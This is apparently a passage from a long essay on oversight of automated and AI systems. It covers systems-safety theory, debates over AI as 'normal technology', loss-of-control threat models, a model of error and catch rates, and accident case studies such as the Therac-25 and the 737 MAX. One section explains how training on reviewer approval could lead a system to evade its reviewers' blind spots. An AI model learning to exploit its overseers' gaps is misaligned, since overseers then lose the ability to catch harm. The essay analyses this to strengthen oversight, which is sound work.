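For the deletion script, the constraint is that no record less than seven years old may be deleted. The script's process model is an assumption about the date format, which becomes false when a colleague changes that format. No feedback corrects it, because nobody set up the system to compare the number of deletions with the previous night's. An investigator would find no broken component, but would soon see the problem by looking for whatever was supposed to enforce the constraint. Leveson argues that most losses involving software are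 of this type, in which the program does what its developers intended, but they had a wrong or incomplete idea of the setting.

The theory also covers people and institutions. Before the explosion at the Texas City oil refinery, alarms and level sensors did not work, and operators had poor procedures and a control board that did not give them accurate information. Managers ignored warnings from the company's own audits. The staff at the controls were a human checkpoint, but they could not see the state of the plant.

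Leveson's theory therefore requires more than a person at each dangerous point. In systems safety, the engineering discipline that grew around this work, safety is an *emergent* property. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) explains that safety depends on how the parts interact, and accidents can happen even when every part meets its specification. Someone who looks only for the missing checkpoint may install a reviewer but leave in place the production pressure that will make the reviewer useless. At Bhopal, economic pressure was one reason the plant turned off protective equipment, including refrigeration.

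Leveson defines risk by how effectively the controls can enforce the constraints, instead of by the probability and severity of failures. This makes it almost true by definition that danger lies in weak control, and a regulator can't tell from the definition alone whether to worry first about a badly controlled thermostat or a badly controlled reactor. Leveson says scientific comparisons with the older methods are only beginning. Leveson also expects AI to make control harder, because operators who supervise automation already get confused about what state the system is in.

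### Keeping capable systems from gaining power

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor apply this engineering tradition to advanced AI in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society over decades while people remained in control. They describe the usual worry as a causal chain in which AI systems gain power, meaning the ability to change their environment, as they become more capable, and this growing power leads to loss of control. People who fear superintelligence tend to think nobody can stop capable systems from gaining power, so they try to ensure that powerful systems want what people want. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect capabilities to keep rising, but they would break the chain earlier by denying capable systems dangerous amounts of power.

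Most of Narayanan and Kapoor's tools come from ordinary engineering. Under the principle of *least privilege*, a system gets only the access its task requires. Circuit breakers stop a process when it crosses a safety limit, and designers can make actions reversible. Simple, reliable AI systems can supervise more capable but less predictable ones. Narayanan and Kapoor expect a growing share of human work to consist of this kind of control.

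Narayanan and Kapoor's confidence that organisations will use these tools is based on how organisations adopt technology. If a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible ignored traffic laws or stole the paperclips, a company would stop using it long before putting it in charge of a factory. Regulators and customers also punish carelessness. Among developers of self-driving cars, Waymo had the strongest safety record and did best commercially, while Uber had to sell its self-driving unit and Cruise lost its licence. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that social media went differently, because it is hard to prove that a recommendation algorithm caused a particular harm. Their optimism is therefore most convincing where harm is visible and easy to trace to a company.

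Narayanan and Kapoor also list about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals by predicting their behaviour, in areas such as criminal justice, insurance and child protection. Most use simple, decades-old statistical methods. They take this as evidence that organisations adopt complex AI slowly where mistakes are serious. It also means that fairly simple systems already help decide who goes to jail or which families get a visit from social services, so a regulator who looked only at the most capable models would miss them.

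Narayanan and Kapoor argue against having a person approve every action. They say this usually removes much of the benefit of automation, so the reviewer ends up approving actions without checking them or the system loses out to a less safe rival. They prefer audits, and monitoring that calls in a person when something looks wrong. But a rival that saves money by skipping approvals can also save money by skipping audits. They answer that regulation should make companies bear the cost of unsafe products, so their proposal also depends on a regulator with enough information and authority to enforce it.

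The essay excludes military AI on the grounds that it involves classified capabilities and has its own dynamics. This omits the setting where it may be hardest to keep power away from capable systems. Armed forces want AI partly for the power it brings, fear falling behind their rivals, and keep much of their work hidden from outside inspectors. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that nuclear weapons produced an arms race, but for accidents with civilian AI they prefer a comparison with nuclear energy, which produced no such race because countries mostly suffer the effects of their own accidents.

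### A prediction about forecasting

Narayanan and Kapoor are confident in human control partly because they think AI will rarely be far ahead of people who use AI themselves. They think people in many fields already perform close to the limit that chance allows. So they predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly teams with simple software tools, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections.

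By 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute had found that language models forecast better than the median member of the public. The models still trailed *superforecasters*, people with an outstanding record of accurate predictions, by about 20 per cent, or roughly a year of progress at recent rates. The institute extended the trend in a straight line and projected that the models would match superforecasters by mid-2027.

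These results don't refute the prediction as literally stated, since it concerns trained people, not the general public. If human performance is close to the limit set by chance, AI's progress should level off near the superforecasters' performance. A clear lead over them would refute the prediction and undermine the hope that overseers with AI tools can keep up with AI. But it would not show that people can't limit what AI can affect, since even a system that predicts elections perfectly can't move money without access to an account.

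They make the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own interests, which matters for any model that can only display text. The evidence for this is harder to interpret. In one evaluation they discuss, some participants only had to say whether they believed a claim, and others could at most give up a £20 bonus to charity, which is not much like persuading an employee to hand over a password.

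### The reply that AI is not normal technology

Critics of the essay reply that AI is not normal technology, even if it spreads slowly. Earlier machines extended what people could do with their own minds, whereas AI does some of the thinking and can act on its conclusions. A technology may take decades to reach every office and still be unlike anything before it, so slow adoption is weak evidence that AI is normal.

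The critics also object to measuring AI against "people acting with the help of AI", because any improvement in the AI then counts as an improvement in the people. In chess, teams of a person and a computer did better than computers alone for some years, until the person had nothing left to add. Narayanan and Kapoor regard chess as a special case in which speed matters unusually much. But AI has also overtaken human experts at predicting the shapes of proteins and proved results that mathematicians had failed to prove for years, and neither task has to be done quickly.

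Another dispute concerns the kind of uncertainty involved. Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment, in which AI causes disaster by acting against its developers' or users' intent, a *speculative* risk, because it may turn out to be zero. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which seemed in early 2025 to have a 2 per cent chance of hitting Earth until further measurements ruled out an impact. Critics think nuclear war is a better comparison, because the risk from AI depends on countless decisions people have not yet made about how to use it, which no measurement today can settle. They add that market pressure discourages frequent mistakes but may do little to prevent a rare and enormous one, particularly among companies that believe they must reach superintelligence first.

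These replies are stronger against the claim that assisted humans will keep up than against the proposal to restrict access. A company can revoke a system's access to its bank account even if the system is better at finance than everyone on the staff. The critics doubt that companies will do so once such systems make money, and the same doubt is MIRI's reason for wanting to halt the work altogether.

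Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, treat AI as unlike conventional technology but still reject the simple inference from more capable AI to greater danger. They compare the capabilities of AI that have real consequences, *C*<sub>AI</sub>, with society's capacity to understand, monitor and interrupt it, *C*<sub>control</sub>, and call the difference the capability–control gap:

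*G* = *C*<sub>AI</sub> − *C*<sub>control</sub>

The gap widens whenever capability grows faster than control. Existing safeguards may still have enough margin to handle this, while a gap that stays constant may have been unsafe from the start. Neither capability nor control has an agreed unit, so the formula helps people think about the problem but can't be used to calculate a risk. Sienicki and Sienicki also note that systems of limited ability can be hard to control if people use them widely enough or connect them to important decisions.

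### Acting on context, affordances and permissions

Stix and colleagues recommend similar measures but are much less optimistic. They would have governments examine a system's affordances and permissions, and also its *deployment context*, which combines its use with its environment. An AI system that transcribes old documents in a military archive and one that helps select targets are both in a military environment, but only the second use is high-stakes. A context is high-stakes if a malfunction could do severe damage and could spread from system to system because of complexity or lack of time. These conditions are close to Perrow's. Their examples of high-stakes contexts are critical infrastructure, military operations and AI research itself. They would not let AI directly control nuclear weapons, whatever the benefits.

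They give specific reasons for not relying on capability thresholds. Researchers disagree, for instance, on whether a system must be able to copy itself to escape control. Companies' thresholds for AI research are also hard to compare. One of Anthropic's was whether a model could replace an entry-level researcher, while one of Google DeepMind's was whether a model had substantially sped up AI progress. And separate thresholds for each capability may miss a system that is dangerous because it can combine several moderate abilities. An administrator can withdraw a system's permission to create cloud accounts without settling any of these questions.

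Stix and colleagues do not expect such limits to hold forever. As systems improve, companies and governments will have stronger reasons to give them wide access in important places. Society would then reach what they call a *state of vulnerability*, in which a system has, or could get, enough capability and access to cause loss of control if something triggers it. The trigger could be misalignment or a "pure malfunction", an error in a system whose goals are as its makers intended. For example, some older GPT models, when asked about a rare string of characters, explained the word "distribute" instead. No one had predicted this error or trained the models to deceive. Malfunctions would therefore remain even if the alignment problem were completely solved, and Stix and colleagues conclude that most paths from a state of vulnerability eventually end in loss of control.

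Suppose a system has a 1 per cent chance of a serious malfunction every year. The chance of a century without one is 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or about 37 per cent, and over 500 years it falls below 1 per cent. But if engineers start at 1 per cent and halve the risk each year, the chance of never having a serious malfunction stays at about 98 per cent. Whether a serious malfunction is almost certain to happen eventually therefore depends on whether safety keeps improving faster than new dangers appear, which nobody can guarantee.

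A malfunction does not by itself mean a loss of control, because a system that produces nonsense does not usually resist being switched off, though a misaligned one might. Malfunctions are most dangerous where a single action can do the damage, or where failures spread faster than people can react. That is a good reason to begin with the deployment context, however intelligent the system is.

### A model with three numbers

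A simple model brings these ideas together. The expected-harm formula *n*(1 − *c*)*h* took the number of harmful attempts, *n*, as given. Splitting it into how much a system does and how often it errs gives:

harmful events = actions × error rate × (1 − catch rate)

Suppose an AI system takes one million actions a year and makes a harmful error in one of every 10,000. It makes 100 such errors, reviewers catch 90 per cent of them, and 10 get through. Its successor makes an error in only one of every 100,000 actions, so the company uses it 50 times as much. The reviewers now have far more to look at and seldom see anything wrong, and they catch only half the errors. The new system makes 500 errors and causes 250 harmful events, 25 times as many as before.

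| Situation | Actions | Errors | Catch rate | Harmful events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original system | 1 million | 100 | 90% | 10 |
| Better system, same use and same reviewing | 1 million | 10 | 90% | 1 |
| Better system, same use, weaker reviewing | 1 million | 10 | 50% | 5 |
| Better system, 50 times the use, same reviewing | 50 million | 500 | 90% | 50 |
| Better system, 50 times the use, weaker reviewing | 50 million | 500 | 50% | 250 |

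Greater accuracy alone would have cut the harm to a tenth. Even with the weaker reviewing, the better system would have done less harm than the old one if the company had not used it more. But the company used it more, and the reviewers trusted it, because it was more capable, so the example does not support the claim that capability is irrelevant.

To keep harm at the original 10 events, the reviewers would have to catch 98 per cent of the 500 errors. Even reviewing each action as carefully as before would be expensive. If each review takes ten seconds, a million actions take about 2,800 hours a year, and 50 million take about 139,000. A company that bought the system to save labour is unlikely to pay for that. It would probably do better to limit what the system can do without review, so that reviewers see only the few actions that could cause serious harm.

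The model counts events without weighting them by severity. Ten deleted databases, for example, are worse than 250 misspelt names. Someone who expects more capable systems to cause larger disasters could therefore accept every number in the table and still worry most about capability.

### Errors with a common cause

The average of 10 harmful events is a fair guide to an ordinary year only if errors happen more or less independently, as when a clerk occasionally mistypes a digit. But the deletion script is right every night until the date format changes, and then it gets thousands of records wrong at once.

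Suppose that the original system makes no scattered errors, but that once every ten years a fault corrupts 1,000 actions together, which still averages 100 errors a year. The reviewers have a 90 per cent chance of noticing the fault, and if they do, they stop all 1,000 actions. On average, 10 harmful events a year still get through, but they arrive as a single disaster of 1,000 about once a century. The company could have decades of perfect results and learn almost nothing about the risk.

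A second check also adds less protection when it can fail for the same reason as the first. If two independent reviewers each catch 90 per cent of the original system's 100 errors, only one error gets past both. But if both rely on the same faulty database, or are copies of the same AI model, the second may miss the same errors as the first, and 10 get through, as they would with one reviewer. Leveson gives such common-mode failures as one reason redundancy disappoints, and Sienicki and Sienicki warn that institutions sharing the same models may all fail together. Any plan to use AI to supervise AI has this problem, unless the supervisor differs from the system it supervises in ways that keep it from missing the same errors.

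### Harmful actions that fit the gaps in the check

The model also treats the catch rate as a fixed property of the reviewers. That is reasonable for errors unrelated to the reviewing, but not for a system that learns from it. For example, 90 of the original system's 100 harmful actions might be of kinds the reviewers recognise as harmful, and the other 10 of kinds they don't. If developers train the system on the reviewers' approvals, it will learn to avoid the kinds they recognise. At best, it stops taking those 90 actions. The other 10 still get through, so the catch rate falls from 90 per cent to zero even though no one is worse off. At worst, it replaces the 90 with harmful actions the reviewers can't recognise, and all 100 get through.

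The system in this example need not intend to deceive anyone. Training selects whatever passes review, much as Wiener's war machine would learn whatever wins on points. A system that could model its reviewers might go further and choose the moment or the wording most likely to get approval. Narayanan and Kapoor regard deception as an engineering problem and point out that defenders have advantages, such as being able to examine a system's internal workings and use AI to detect deception. These advantages may well be enough for some systems. But a 90 per cent catch rate for accidental errors does not show how well the same reviewers would do against a system that has learned what they overlook.

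Capability matters most to the argument about checks when a system can study its reviewer, which a crude script cannot do. That ability is also a reason to prefer hard limits, such as a cap on how many records a system may delete in a night, provided the system has no permission to change them and can't find a way to give itself that permission.

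## Case reports: simple automated systems that caused disasters

Between 1985 and 2019, a radiotherapy machine, an air-defence missile system, a share-trading program and a flight-control program all caused disasters that investigators later reconstructed in detail. Each system followed fixed rules and could not learn, persuade anyone or study its supervisors. The cases therefore show how much harm a system can do without intelligence, and what the people nearby could do about it.

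### The Therac-25 overdoses

The Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine, gave six patients massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987. Its manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), had installed only eleven. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) is the standard account and draws on lawsuits and regulators' files. Little is known about how AECL developed and tested the software because, as Leveson notes in *Medical Devices*, no official body investigated the accidents.

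The Therac-25 treated shallow tumours with a weak electron beam spread by magnets. For deeper ones, it raised the current about a hundredfold and aimed the beam at a target that turned it into X-rays, which then passed through a filter that absorbed much of their energy. A rotating turntable moved the right equipment into place. If the strong beam came on with the turntable in the wrong position, the patient would get many times the intended dose. Older machines had switches and circuits to prevent this, but the manufacturer, AECL, left many of them out of the Therac-25 and relied on software instead. In its 1983 safety analysis, AECL put the probability that the computer would select the wrong energy at one in 100 billion, without justifying the figure, and left out programming errors.

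On 21 March 1986, at a cancer centre in Tyler, Texas, an experienced operator typed "x" for X-rays, noticed that the prescription called for electrons, and corrected the letter. The correction took less than eight seconds. The machine needed about eight seconds to set its magnets, and the program looked for corrections only at the start of that period, so it kept the beam settings for X-rays. Another part of the program, running at the same time, used the corrected letter and moved the turntable to the electron position. As far as Leveson and Turner could tell, the software never compared the beam settings with the turntable position. The patient was due to receive 180 rads, but later simulations suggested a dose of 16,500 to 25,000 rads in less than a second.

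The operator's screen showed "Malfunction 54" and a treatment pause, which indicated a minor problem. The dose display showed only 6 of the 202 units requested, because the beam was so intense that it had overwhelmed the sensor. The manual did not explain the code. The operator was outside a shielded room, with the video display unplugged and the audio monitor broken, and pressed "P" to proceed, as operators usually did after a pause. The patient was getting up to find help when the beam came on again, and he died five months later.

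Pressing "P" was an ordinary response. A therapist at another clinic reported that the machine had about 40 low-dose malfunctions on some days. An operator involved in one of the overdoses testified that training had given the impression that the machine's many safety mechanisms made an overdose virtually impossible. Nobody could have interrupted the first dose at Tyler, but an accurate dose reading might have prevented the second.

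AECL had far more time. In July 1985 a patient in Hamilton, Ontario, received an estimated 13,000 to 17,000 rads after an operator repeatedly pressed "P" while the display showed "no dose". AECL suspected a faulty switch, although its engineers could not reproduce the fault. It changed the design and told hospitals that the machine was now at least 100,000 times safer. When a patient in Yakima, Washington, developed a striped burn that winter, the hospital's staff doubted that the machine was responsible, partly because of this claim. A consultant had recommended an independent turntable sensor in September 1985, and Canada's radiation regulator asked for one in November. The regulator also wanted dose errors to stop the treatment completely. AECL did neither, but cut the number of times an operator could press "P" from five to three.

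After the first Tyler accident, engineers could not reproduce the malfunction, and the centre put the machine back into service on 7 April. Four days later it gave another patient a fatal overdose. The centre's physicist, Fritz Hager, immediately took it out of service and worked with the operator until they could produce Malfunction 54 at will. AECL's engineer could reproduce it only after Hager explained that it required fast typing. Correcting this error did not make the software safe. In January 1987 an unrelated error gave a patient at Yakima an estimated 8,000 to 10,000 rads instead of 86. A counter returned to zero on every 256th pass, which made the program skip its turntable check.

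The older Therac-20 also contained the programming error behind the Tyler deaths. At the University of Chicago, the physicist Frank Borger noticed that fuses blew whenever a new class of students started using the machine, and traced this to the unusual ways they corrected entries. Protective circuits kept the beam from coming on, so the error was only a nuisance there. The two models differed in other ways, and Leveson and Turner warn against attributing an accident to a single cause. Still, the comparison is good evidence that a simple circuit, which needed no human attention, could have prevented the Tyler overdoses. The final repairs to the Therac-25 included a circuit that shut off the beam after one abnormal pulse, whatever the software did.

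### The Patriot and the friendly aircraft

Williams and Yampolskiy consider accidents with automated weapons especially dangerous because a missile system can kill people even when it works as intended. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18, killing three people. The Tornado, shot down over Kuwait on 22 March, is the better documented case.

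According to the British inquiry, whose findings are in the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the Patriot battery's main job was to protect ground troops from Iraqi ballistic missiles, but it could also defend itself against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar transmitters. As the Tornado descended towards its base, its flight path matched the Patriot computer's criteria for such a missile. The criteria were very broad because they covered weapons from all over the world, not just those Iraq was likely to have.

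The Tornado's device for answering electronic "friend or foe" signals had a fault, probably in its power supply, and gave the aircrew no warning. The Patriot crew saw a symbol for a missile coming directly at them, sent the signal and got no reply. The battery lacked the codes for a second, unencrypted version of the signal that all coalition aircraft used. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only by radio relay through a neighbouring battery. They had about a minute to decide and fired.

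The crew followed their rules of engagement. Their training had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had not focused on recognising false alarms. The inquiry thought that if they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed. McCarthy (2013), in *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention*, points out that the battery depended on a single source of identification, which failed. The crew had the authority to hold fire, but their approval added little protection because nearly everything they knew about the aircraft came from the equipment that had misidentified it.

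The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, found that the Patriot's largely automatic operation suited a heavy missile attack but not the 2003 Iraq war. In 30 days, Patriots engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. With so few missiles among so many aircraft, even a very accurate classifier would raise many false alarms. Suppose it recognised every real missile and mistook an aircraft for a missile on only one sortie in 10,000. It would raise about four false alarms and nine correct ones, so almost a third of its alarms would be wrong. A crew that always trusted it would fire at about four friendly aircraft.

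The Board still judged the Patriot's missile defence a substantial success, since none of the nine missiles caused any damage. It recommended more operator control, better communication between air-defence systems and repairs to the friend-or-foe system, which had performed poorly in many training exercises. Giving operators more control may slow the response to a real missile, when the crew has little time to spare.

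ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) argues that the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed once a weapon enters service, and so favours certification before the military awards a contract. The broad criteria and the training support this argument, but the missing codes and communications equipment fit it less well, because a commander could have corrected those deployment failures without redesigning the weapon.

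The Board's full report is classified, and its members often had too little data to establish exact causes. The think tank CNAS (2017), which published a later study by the Army psychologist John Hawley, attributed the two shootdowns to a complex mix of human and machine failures.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On 1 August 2012 Knight Capital, a broker that accounted for about a tenth of trading in listed US shares, made 4 million unintended trades in 45 minutes. The loss of more than $460 million nearly bankrupted it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital's massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013). The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) investigated and set out its findings in *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013), as part of a settlement in which Knight neither admitted nor denied them.

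The program at fault was a router, which divided customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. The error took nine years to develop:

1. In 2003 Knight stopped using a routine called Power Peg but left it on the router's servers.
2. In 2005 Knight moved the counter that made Power Peg stop once it had completed an order. Nobody tested the routine again.
3. In late July 2012 a technician installed new code on seven of the eight servers and missed the last. The new code reused a setting that had once activated Power Peg.
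4. On 1 August the eighth server received orders with that setting and started Power Peg. Without the counter, it kept sending orders.

Just 212 customer orders led to about 1,500 trades a second. Another part of Knight's system had recorded that the orders were complete, but the router never received this information.

Knight's staff had some warning. Starting at 8:01 that morning, before the market opened at 9:30, an internal system sent them 97 emails containing the words "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. After the opening, senior employees could see a huge position building up in an account with a limit of $2 million. Their monitoring tool did not display the limit, raised no alarm and fell behind when trading was heavy. They also could not quickly tell where the position was coming from, because the account combined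 trades from several sources.

Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system. Its engineers tried to find the problem while the router was still trading, and removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked. Those servers then began running Power Peg as well. The engineers had the authority and technical skill to intervene, but they misunderstood the problem, so their intervention increased the damage.

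Knight had plenty of formal oversight. In November 2010, six months after the flash crash, the SEC had adopted a rule requiring brokers to control the risks of automated trading. Knight's compliance staff concluded that the firm's controls met the rule, but their review mostly consisted of listing the existing controls and confirming that they worked. The staff did not ask what would happen if the router malfunctioned. In March 2012 the chief executive certified that Knight had "processes" to comply. The previous October, one of Knight's trading desks had mistakenly used test data and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight corrected that problem but did not review its controls more broadly. The SEC (2013) announced that Knight would pay $12 million, in the first case under the rule.

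The SEC concluded that Knight could have averted the episode by having a second technician check the installation. A firm-wide limit that automatically blocked further orders would have been a broader safeguard, because it would also have worked against errors nobody had thought of.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019, killed 346 people in total. In both crashes, a flight-control program called MCAS repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down because of a false sensor reading.

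Boeing had added MCAS because the MAX's larger engines changed how the aircraft handled when its nose was high. A vane on each side of the fuselage measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If the angle was too steep, MCAS tilted the horizontal part of the tail to bring the nose down. MCAS relied on one vane at a time, so a false reading from that vane could activate it. Pilots could reverse the movement with a switch on the control column, but MCAS could act again five seconds after they released the switch.

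Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee found in its 2019 report that the vane on the Lion Air aircraft read 21 degrees too high. The fault had also activated MCAS on the aircraft's previous flight. That crew, with a third pilot in the cockpit, cut the power to the motor that moved the tail and reached their destination. They did not mention this step in their maintenance entry. On the next morning's flight, a different captain countered MCAS more than 20 times before handing control to the first officer, who made weaker corrections. The aircraft hit the sea less than 12 minutes after take-off.

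The Lion Air pilots had a working override but did not know that MCAS was causing the problem. Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manuals, and a warning that the two vanes disagreed did not work on most of the fleet. Several other alarms also distracted the crew. A US House committee reported in 2020 that official guidance assumed pilots would respond to such a fault within four seconds. In a 2012 simulator session, a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond and judged the result catastrophic.

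After the first crash, Boeing and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, reminded pilots how to cut the power to the motor. The Ethiopian crew did so, but the aircraft was flying so fast that they could not turn the hand wheel that moved the tail. They apparently restored the power, MCAS activated again, and the aircraft crashed six minutes after take-off. Ethiopian investigators blamed MCAS. American and French investigators accepted its role but argued that the Ethiopian report paid too little attention to the crew's actions, including their failure to reduce engine power.

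Regulators and the manufacturer had over four months to act between the crashes. In December 2018 the FAA estimated that, without a fix, the MAX could have about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime. The agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing revised the software. The revised MCAS compares both vanes and does not act if they disagree, which would have prevented its activation in both crashes.

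### The Morris worm

These four machines could do harm only through the equipment their owners had connected to them. In November 1988, Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a program that did not have this limit because it copied itself from one computer to another. It spread by exploiting flaws in common network software and guessing weak passwords, which required no understanding of the computers it reached.

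Morris had tried to limit the copying. Before installing itself, the worm checked whether the computer already had a copy. But an administrator could have blocked it by setting a computer to answer "yes" falsely, so Morris made the worm install another copy anyway one time in seven. The worm reached the same computers far more often than he expected, and the extra copies overwhelmed them. According to the US appeals court that upheld his conviction in 1991, Morris and a friend sent out instructions for stopping the worm, but the network was so clogged that they arrived too late. The worm is commonly estimated to have reached about 6,000 computers, roughly a tenth of the internet at the time, though that figure was largely a guess. Administrators had to clean the computers individually.

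### People were present

| Case | What the machine could do | Who could have stopped it | How long they had and what they could see | What would have broken the chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Therac-25 (Tyler) | Deliver a lethal dose with the turntable in the wrong position | The operator, before the second dose; AECL and regulators | Under a second for the first dose, then a display showing an underdose; months for AECL, with reports of injuries | A circuit independent of the software that shut off the beam |
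| Patriot (Tornado) | Identify an aircraft as a missile and launch when the crew decided to fire | The battery's crew | About a minute; a missile symbol, no friend-or-foe reply and no wider view of the airspace | A working friend-or-foe reply; probably also a short delay |
| Knight Capital | Send orders to exchanges without limit | Engineers and senior staff | 89 minutes of unread emails, then 45 minutes of trading; a growing position with no visible limit or clear source | A second check of the servers, or an automatic trading limit |
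| 737 MAX | Push the nose down repeatedly because of one sensor | The pilots; Boeing and the FAA | Seconds to react and 6 to 12 minutes in the air, amid conflicting alarms; over four months between the crashes | A comparison of both sensors |
| Morris worm | Copy itself to any computer with certain flaws | Administrators, one computer at a time | Hours; slow computers and a warning that came late | Earlier repair of the flaws; a strict limit on copies would have reduced the damage |

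These cases refute the strong capability claim as a way of comparing systems. AlphaGo was far more capable than MCAS and never endangered anyone. The Therac-20 and Therac-25 shared a programming error that was lethal only in the Therac-25, which lacked the protective circuits. The cases do not show that capability is harmless, and one could still argue that any of these machines would have been more dangerous if it could also plan. But greater ability of some kinds would have made them safer, such as the ability to tell a Tornado jet from a missile in the Patriot's case.

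The absence of a human in the loop does not explain these disasters either. The Therac operator started the beam, the Patriot crew launched the missile, Knight's staff watched the position grow, and the pilots fought MCAS for most of both flights. These people were at a checkpoint but could not check the system effectively. The Therac operator and the Lion Air pilots lacked information, the Patriot crew lacked both information and time, and the Ethiopian pilots found that their manual override no longer worked.

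Autonomy does not fully explain these disasters either. In *The Looming Threat of Artificial Unintelligence* (Popular Science, 2015), the law professor Ryan Calo argued that the near-term risks of AI had to do with autonomy, not intelligence. The roboticist Alan Winfield similarly worried about "rather dumb, unintelligent bits of AI having potentially major consequences". Knight's router and MCAS fit this description. But the Therac-25 and the Patriot had little autonomy at the critical moment, because a person approved the action that caused the harm.

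The weak checkpoint claim, that most preventable harm occurs where a check is missing or ineffective, fits the four main cases much better. People had often identified the missing check before the disaster. The consultant recommended a turntable sensor six months before the first Tyler accident. Other groups at Knight already had written procedures for installing code. The House committee later found that a Boeing engineer had asked colleagues in 2015 whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. Most of the checks that would have worked were automatic, and adding another person to watch the same faulty display would have helped much less.

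### What accident reports leave out

Investigators study these machines because something went wrong, which makes it hard to tell how much the weak checks contributed. If nine in ten automated systems had weak checks, about nine in ten disasters would involve weak checks even if weak checks made no difference. Measuring their effect also requires knowing how many systems with weak checks ran safely and how often systems with good checks failed. The Therac-20 provides a small part of this comparison, as does the Lion Air crew that overcame the fault the night before the crash.

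Accident reports seldom include the number of safe uses. The Tyler centre treated more than 500 patients over two years before its first overdose, but nobody has published a comparable count for all eleven Therac-25s. The Patriot's record is unusually complete. The Defense Science Board estimated that Patriot batteries could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, so two shootdowns may reflect a very low error rate. That doesn't make the rate acceptable, but it shows how a system can work almost every time and still kill people when it is used widely enough.

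The sample also favours sudden, visible harm. Investigators arrive within hours of a plane crash, but Michigan's automated system for detecting unemployment fraud wrongly accused people for nearly two years. Hindsight adds another bias. A second check looks obvious once investigators know which server the technician missed, but beforehand it was one of many precautions that needed money and attention.

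The harm in all these cases had limits. The Therac-25 could injure only the patient on the table, and Knight could shut down its router once its staff understood enough to do so. Even the worm, which spread beyond Morris's control, did not adapt when administrators began removing it. The cases therefore can't test the argument that a capable system might seek more power or resist attempts to stop it. In 2021, Williams and Yampolskiy counted 92 incidents in an AI accident database and found only two in which the AI itself could be seen as malicious. In one, a video-game opponent exploited a bug, and in the other, Wikipedia bots kept undoing one another's edits. These incidents involved only the systems people had built by then, so they are a poor basis for estimating how often much more capable ones would turn against their users.

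## Comparisons and experiments on whether human checks work

Between October 2013 and August 2015, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency used a program to find fraud. The program decided most cases by itself and passed others to an investigator. The results allow a rough comparison of decisions made with and without an investigator, which accident reports seldom permit.

### One fraud program, with and without investigators

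The program, MiDAS, compared claimants' reports with employers' and treated discrepancies as possible fraud. Undark's *Government's Use of Algorithm Serves Up False Fraud Charges* reports that MiDAS then usually sent a questionnaire to an online mailbox, which people had little reason to open once their benefits had ended. If they did not answer within ten days, it sent a letter charging them with fraud. After another 30 days the agency began taking money from their wages and tax refunds, including a penalty of up to four times the original overpayment.

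Some of its rules were crude. Kevin Grifka earned $9,407.13 in early 2015 before losing his job in February. According to a lawsuit, the agency divided this sum by the 13 weeks of the quarter and concluded that he had earned $723.62 every week, including the weeks when he was out of work and claiming benefits.

In 2016 the agency reviewed 22,427 of these cases and overturned 93 per cent of them (FOX 17, 2016). That figure made MiDAS notorious, but the final rate was lower. Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) covers 62,784 cases. The agency reversed 85 per cent of the 40,195 fraud findings that the computer had made alone, and 44 per cent of the 22,589 that an investigator had also handled. If the first 22,427 cases were all computer-only, the agency reversed about three-quarters of the remaining computer-only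 findings.

Investigators may not have caused the halved error rate, because nobody assigned the cases at random and the ones that reached an investigator may have differed from the start. Those cases also included contact with the claimant, so some of the improvement may have come from hearing the claimant's side. Faulty data affected the results too. Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate* describes records suggesting that the agency lost or corrupted information when it moved files from its old computer. MiDAS also could not read some documents that claimants had faxed. A program with complete files would have made fewer mistakes, with or without a reviewer.

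In most reversed cases, people had received too much but had not intended to cheat, so a reversal did not always mean the claimant had been entitled to the money.

The investigators' own record was poor. By May 2017 the agency had reviewed 14,454 of the cases with staff involvement and reversed 47.5 per cent. Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) attributes 72 per cent of these reversals to the averaging of wages over a whole quarter, and only 15 per cent to new information from the claimant. The agency had averaged Grifka's wages in the same way, a practice that the US Department of Labor later disallowed. An investigator who accepts the program's rule will repeat its mistakes, however carefully they read the file.

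Claimants could also appeal to a judge, but few did. Appeals resolved 4,955 cases, about 7 per cent of the total. Many people had moved and never received the letter, and in one month of 2014 the agency left about 90 per cent of more than 260,000 phone calls unanswered. In April 2014 one judge threw out a fraud finding and blamed a "glitch" in MiDAS. But each ruling cleared only one claimant, and the agency let the program go on deciding cases alone for another 15 months.

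### False warnings of nuclear attack

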